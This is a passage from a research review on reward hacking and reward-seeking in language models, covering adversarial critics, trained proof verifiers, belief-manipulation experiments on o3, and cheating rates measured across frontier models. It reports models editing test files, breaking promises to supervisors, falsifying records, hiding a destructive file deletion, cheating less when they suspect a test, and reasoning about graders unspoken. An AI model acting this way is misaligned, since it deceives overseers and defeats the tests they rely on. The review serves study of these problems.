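The generator can keep improving under such a judge as long as right answers receive more reward on average than wrong ones. If the critic's attacks lead the judge to accept only 10 percent of right answers and 2 percent of wrong ones, training still favours right answers, although the signal is weak and noisy.

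Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems at the start. They think this led Wells and colleagues to cap its reasoning at 768 tokens, which made the setting less realistic. The published curves also came from a single random seed. Still, both studies found that the critic learned to exploit the judge. In DeepMind's study, this ruined training until the researchers limited the critic's words.

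### Whether the critic has to be trained

A critic that never trains cannot learn such tricks. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this by using best-of-n instead of training. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged them. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if either side picked its most successful attempt out of several.

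In Arcadia Alignment's tests on programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge liked best raised the judge's score but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique to each solution removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critique brought no significant further gain. Arcadia Alignment concludes that most of the benefit came from having a critic at all.

In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, frozen critics did no better than the judge alone. The optimisation method may explain the difference. Best-of-n picks among solutions the model already writes, separately for each question. Reinforcement learning can find a habit that gets past the same critic on every question, and a frozen critic can't adapt. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that spread across questions.

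### Critics whose claims get checked

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained the critic but did not reward it for condemning correct outputs. Their critic names one specific, probable fault in an output, such as a false statement in a biography or an input that breaks a program. An external validator then checks only that claim. If the validator confirms the fault, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

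The method rests on a simple identity. Let R(c) be 1 if an output meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't. The output is fully correct only if

$$\min_{c} R(c) = 1$$

Finding the minimum by brute force means checking every requirement. A good critic identifies one that fails, so a single check is enough. After training, the longer biographies contained about 27 facts each, of which 3 were wrong. Checking one fact at random would find an error only 11 percent of the time, so the method depends almost entirely on how well the critic chooses which fact to check.

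For Qwen3-8B, training with the critic raised the share of correct facts in these biographies from 65 to 89 percent and needed 77,000 checks. Checking every fact during training reached 87 percent but needed 439,000 checks. Training against an ordinary reward model reached 72 percent.

Wu and colleagues also froze the critic in some runs. In programming, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42 to 34 percent as the generator learned to avoid them, while a critic that kept training stayed above 39 percent. The final programs were only slightly worse, solving 92.1 percent of benchmark problems with the frozen critic and 93.3 percent with the trained one, a difference of two problems out of 164. In the biographies, the generator evaded the frozen critic by writing less. For the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, 82.5 percent of facts were correct with the frozen critic and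 81.7 percent with the trained one, but the frozen critic led to only 18 correct facts per biography instead of 22.

When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell from 61.9 percent before training to 60.7 percent after. The contest between critic and generator didn't produce accuracy without the validator's information about what was true, which came from comparing claims with Wikipedia or running tests on the code.

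### Retraining the judge

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 Pong experiment showed that a reward model needs fresh comparisons as the policy changes. LLM judges likewise need fresh verdicts to train on, but these must come from something more reliable than the judge. Suppose a policy learns a convincing error and the judge accepts it. If the developer retrains the judge on its own verdicts, the error enters the training data as an example of good work. The judge then accepts the error more confidently, the policy produces it more often, and their agreement looks like progress.

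Mathematical proofs are a good test case because experts can check a proof written in ordinary language, but no simple program can. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with 17,503 competition problems and had mathematicians grade a sample of model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They trained a judge, which they call a verifier, to list the faults in a proof and then predict its grade. The judge's reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the expert's.

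A verifier could still get full marks under this reward by grading a bad proof correctly while inventing the faults it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses too, and used those grades to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the grade. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the grades. Because the verifier was trained to raise that same score, some of the rise could come from analyses that scored higher without being better.

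The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also had to grade its own work, and its total reward was

$$0.76 \times \text{proof grade} + 0.24 \times \text{quality of self-assessment}$$

A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the self-assessment reports its faults and nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. This encourages the model to look for errors in its proof before it finishes. But a wrong proof can still earn 1 if the verifier misses the error.

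The researchers retrained the verifier on new proofs so that it could keep up with the improving prover. At first, experts graded these proofs with help from the verifier's analyses. In the last two rounds, the system graded them without people. It ran many independent analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier check any faults they reported. If enough analyses agreed on a confirmed fault, the proof got the lowest grade those analyses gave. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof counted as correct. The system set aside unclear cases.

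Repeating the analysis helps when the verifier sometimes detects a fault. If it detects a particular error one time in ten, it has about a 0.1 percent chance of missing that error in 64 independent attempts. But 64 attempts are no better than one for a kind of error it never detects, and retraining then teaches it to treat the bad proof as sound. In DeepSeek's quality checks, the automatic grades agreed well with experts' judgements.

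The better evidence comes from experts outside the loop, who graded the final model's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The search behind these results started with 64 proofs for each problem and used 64 analyses of each proof. If the prover had mainly learned to fool its verifier, experts would have rejected much of this work.

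*QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small prover that first learned to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2 and then trained on rubric scores from gpt-oss-20b, without a KL penalty. Its developers looked for a judge that agreed with human graders and was fast enough to use during training.

### Fresh labels for hard cases

Newer general-purpose models still accept many invalid proofs in advanced mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting accepted 27 percent of them and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62 percent. The researchers then trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a specialised verifier, using about 2,000 expert labels. They chose many of the proofs because existing verifiers were uncertain about them. The table shows how each change affected the model's mistakes on 94 proofs outside its training data.

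| Verifier | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48% | 24% |
| Trained with rewards for sound reasons | 28% | 34% |
| With extra expert labels on hard cases | 20% | 43% |
| With added examples of valid proofs | 23% | 19% |
| Accepting only if eight checks all agree | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 20% | 37% |

Training on the extra labels helped the verifier catch more errors but made it too strict, because proofs that confuse verifiers are mostly bad. To restore the balance, the researchers had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions, then had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro confirm the repairs. The final verifier therefore also learned from model verdicts, and any proof with faults that both models missed would have entered its training data as valid.

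A developer who retrains a judge only on its failures may thus get one that rejects too much correct work. That is usually the safer error, but on hard problems the judge would reject many of the few correct proofs a prover finds. The researchers used this verifier to score other models and did not train a prover against it, so its 15 percent false-positive rate applies to ordinary proofs, not to proofs from a prover trained to pass it.

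A program can supply some of these labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes verifiers trained on 10,634 proofs whose steps were labelled using Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The finished verifier reads ordinary mathematical English and no longer needs Lean. It did better on four of five benchmarks than a verifier trained on an older set of human labels. Part of the gain may come simply from training on proofs, since the older labels covered a different kind of solution. All the faulty examples came from Claude, so other models may make errors that the verifier has never seen. The verifier's developers suggest using it as a reward but have not reported doing so.

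### Where the correct verdicts come from

| Method | Source of correct verdicts | Result when used to train a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Code critic, McAleese and colleagues | The person who inserted the bug | Not tested |
| Debate, Kenton and colleagues | None in training; stored answers for measurement | Less hacking in competition mathematics |
| Adversarial critic, Wu and colleagues | Wikipedia or software tests | More accurate biographies, slightly better code |
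| Checked verifier, Shao and colleagues | Experts, later the verifier's own repeated checks | Proofs that experts accepted |
| Retrained verifier, *AdvancedMathBench* | Experts and, for repaired proofs, other models | Not tested |
| Step verifier, *LeanPRM* | Lean | Not tested |

Adversarial critics only work when each claim they make can be checked. They can still extend exact checking to longer outputs such as a biography, which has no answer key as a whole but consists mostly of sentences that are either true or false. The same method could cover the citations in a research report or the calculations in a business plan, but it couldn't establish whether the plan was wise.

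DeepSeek went further by using a proof verifier to train a prover on work that no program could grade. This works in mathematics because experts largely agree on whether a proof is valid and can usually confirm a reported gap easily. The researchers who scored AI safety proposals for *TASTE* often still disagreed after discussing them, so a meta-verifier for such proposals would learn from much less reliable grades.

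Debate is the only one of these methods that needs no correct verdicts during training, which makes it the most promising for advice, strategy and other open-ended work. So far, the evidence that it reduces hacking comes from mathematics problems with stored answers. In mathematics, the judge can also settle a dispute itself by redoing the calculation. If a generator and a critic disagree about whether a plan is prudent, the judge may have little basis for a decision except how well each side argues.

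Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such tasks with small models and using a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of the correct answers. This would detect tricks that work only on the weaker judge. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, a stronger judge gave high marks to the same deceptive answers as the weak one. A convincing test would therefore also need people with enough time and expertise to examine a sample of the answers.

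## Models that aim at what the judge wants

A critic or a retrained judge can make verdicts more accurate, but an accurate verdict doesn't show why the policy behaved as it did. A policy may report its failures because it tends to be honest, or because it has worked out that honest reports score well. As long as honest reports do score well, nobody can tell from the reports which reason applies.

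Researchers call anything that scores a model a grader, including a learned judge, a set of software tests or a monitor on a released model. A policy can learn to score well without having any concept of a grader. The policy that ended up writing only "Thought process:" found that loophole by trial and error, and ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins developed because one reward favoured it.

A model can also reason about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a partly trained OpenAI model that was asked for an odd number. Metadata in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, so the model gave an even one.

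Such reasoning weakens the protection a flawed judge gets from low exposure. A model that works out what the judge checks can deliberately write a trick and change its behaviour as soon as it learns the judge has changed.

### What counts as reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can be reward-seeking on programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation. The definition covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that value it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training that would change them.

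*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) explains that reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped is hacking, but it may do so out of habit. A reward-seeking model may never hack if its grader catches every trick.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Reward-seeking is hard to measure by stating in the prompt what the grader wants and seeing whether the model complies, because capable models suspect a test. When researchers tried this, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

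The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals, that described what various authorities preferred. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, because a model could simply have imitated the behavior described.

The preferences concerned trivial matters of programming style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a list comprehension. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer loops. A second copy learned the reverse. If G is the grader, D the other authority, f a feature such as comprehensions and ¬f its opposite, the measure is

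$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 90 percent of its programs and the second in 10 percent. The gap is 80 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both the grader and users would have a gap of zero, and one that followed users would have a negative gap.

The second authority was added because of a failure in early experiments. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required comprehensions. The model began to write comprehensions because it inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law. A model that learns only what the grader likes may similarly infer that users like the same thing. Making users' preferences conflict with the grader's rules out that explanation for the model's behavior.

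To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think it had learned its role less thoroughly than the others, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

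### From 33 to 86 points

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models it had trained to reward-hack. The training rewarded programs that passed software tests, and both models had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version. For each, they averaged the gaps between the grader and each of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law.

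The average gap on comprehensions in short Python tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned the hacking more thoroughly.

Choosing a comprehension over a loop is unrelated to editing a test file, and the invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the training had apparently taught gpt-oss-120b something more general than that trick. The size of the effect is less certain, because the figures of 33 and 86 cover one style feature on one kind of short task. The gap generally grew on the other features and tasks too, but not on all of them.

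Redwood's training used software tests rather than a learned judge, so reward-seeking can grow under a hand-written objective. Replacing the tests with a judge would not by itself prevent it.

### Ordinary capability training

Most developers don't set out to train reward hackers, so the results on OpenAI's o3 are more important. The researchers took four versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. They fine-tuned each version on 36 combinations of beliefs and tested the resulting models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

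On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, while results on conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. A general increase in obedience to authority would have changed both. The gap clearly grew on short Python tasks and on a task about breaking promises, but results were mixed on two other tasks the researchers examined closely.

They then replaced programming style with honesty. In the task about promises, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could finish its work only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

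| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 points, and a task about falsifying records showed the same pattern. The late version had broken the promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep the promise, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A reward-seeker can therefore look very well behaved under a grader that rewards good behaviour.

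These results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. The versions tested had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers also didn't compare learned judges with rule-based checks, so the study doesn't show which produces more reward-seeking.

### Does reward become the goal?

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning. A habit such as writing numbered steps earns a reward only on some tasks, while working out what the grader rewards and producing it earns one on nearly all. Training on many kinds of task should therefore reinforce this strategy more often than any particular habit.

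Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disputed the usual form of this expectation in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that a reward is an event in training that strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations it used to recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in. Training does not automatically make the robot think about reward. If the robot later learns that a button delivers the reward, it has no particular reason to press the button, because training strengthened its interest in rubbish.

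Turner's answer to the objection that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward is that it selects equally for everything that goes with reward. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for reaching goals and for reaching red things. He adds that evolution selected for leaving descendants and produced people who want many other things.

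Turner later limited the claim to policy gradient methods, a family of algorithms that includes the group-relative training used for many language models. The LessWrong forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner also concedes in his essay that training on a broad mix of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward on every task, while strengthening each specific skill only on the tasks that use it.

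The argument also assumes that a system has no thoughts about reward when training begins. That may be true of a robot that starts knowing nothing, but a language model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Turner concedes this in a later reply, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce models that pursue the reward signal for its own sake. He distinguishes fooling a software test from wanting the number the test produces, and points to an Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead Claude, step by step, to edit its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

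The July 2026 study counts against the view that training builds only habits tied to particular tasks, because o3's behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader. It does not refute Turner's narrower claim. He tests whether a model optimises reward by asking if it reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward or finish the task, but not both. Nobody offered o3 that choice. A model might follow the grader because it values approval, or because it has learned to find out how people will assess its work and meet that standard.

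A model that values approval and one that has only learned to meet standards would both exploit a judge's mistakes, so the difference matters little to a developer as long as the judge does the scoring. It would matter if a model had the chance to take control of the scoring, because the model that valued approval would have a reason to do so and the other might not.

### When hacking spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models rewarded for hacking also misbehaved more on other kinds of prompt. According to Højmark and colleagues, telling models during training that the hacking was permitted, a technique called inoculation prompting, partly reduced this effect. This is probably because a model told it may exploit a test does not learn to act against its developers when it does so. Højmark and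 colleagues add that later work still found undesirable behaviour after such training.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a similar spread without reinforcement learning. Models fine-tuned on examples of fairly harmless hacking also hacked in situations where doing so required causing serious harm and evading oversight, though this may have been partly because they recognized they were being tested.

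A model can think more about its graders without misbehaving more widely. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) found that reasoning about rewards and oversight increased during the same o3 run. But when OpenAI's researchers applied some of Anthropic's tests to the model, they found no misaligned behaviour. Successful hacks were very rare throughout that run, so the model may simply have had few rewarded hacks to learn from.

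Cheating can spread between agents without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. On a new problem, agents could not see teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

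When Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was marked as accepted, and most still copied it when it was marked as rejected. Agents that sought only reward should have avoided the rejected cheat. The label had some effect, so the agents' beliefs about the grader probably mattered, but much of the behaviour looks like imitation.

### Better aims or better guesses

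Leading models cheated often until recently. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models exploited bugs in its scoring code even though they could tell that users didn't want this. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies. A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it.

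In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. The tests cover 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using and didn't report it. The table includes results from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's Ukrainian report *OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors* (2026).

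| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are far too large to be chance, but most are between companies. The better evidence that cheating has fallen over time is indirect. In June 2026, METR found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. Five months later, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in about one run in a hundred, though on a different test.

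A low rate could mean that a model no longer wants to cheat, or that it has become better at guessing when someone is checking. Let q be the share of runs in which the model believes it is being tested, t its cheating rate in those runs, and u its rate in the others. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = q\,t + (1 - q)\,u$$

A model that cheats in 0.8 percent of runs, whether or not it believes it is being tested, gets the same score as a model that recognises 95 percent of the tests, never cheats in those, and cheats in 16 percent of the rest.

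One way to separate these cases is to change whether the model believes it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, LessWrong, 2026) did this in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding a sentence describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent.

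If the sentence only convinced Fable 5.2 that it was in a test, its rate when it suspects nothing is at least 34 percent. If the model already suspected a test in half of the original runs, that rate would be 61 percent. But the model may also have taken the sentence as a sign that shortcuts were unwelcome. A well-meaning model that was unsure whether a shortcut was allowed would then have stopped for a good reason. peralice calls the results very tentative because the work took only a couple of days.

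Another way is to look for cheating that doesn't resemble the usual tests. Gray Swan's test had found no difference between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but on peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was hard to see. Its descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, which peralice at first took for grading errors. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a task from an ordinary programming benchmark.

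Training or selecting models using a learned judge's verdicts on cheating can favour cheats that the judge misses. The UK AI Security Institute uses an LLM to search its test records for cases, and treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the LLM may overlook some.

A model's written reasoning can't settle the matter either. On the record-falsifying task, the share of answers that contained reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9 percent in the late version of o3 to 2.7 percent in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had acquired better reasons or had stopped writing the old ones down. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic also looked inside the network of Claude Fable 5 and found unspoken reasoning about graders that grew during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation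 of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, so at least some of its success in training had depended on that representation.

The most direct test would repeat the July 2026 experiment on the models at the top of Gray Swan's list. A model with better aims should keep its promise to a supervisor whichever behaviour it believes the grader rewards, while one that is only better at guessing what the grader wants should keep it only when it believes the grader rewards honesty. The test requires fine-tuning the model on documents meant to change its beliefs about the grader, so the companies that make closed models would largely have to run it themselves. Even if a model kept its promise almost equally often under both beliefs, the result would need careful checking, because the documents might have failed to change its beliefs, or a capable model might have recognised the new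 beliefs as planted.
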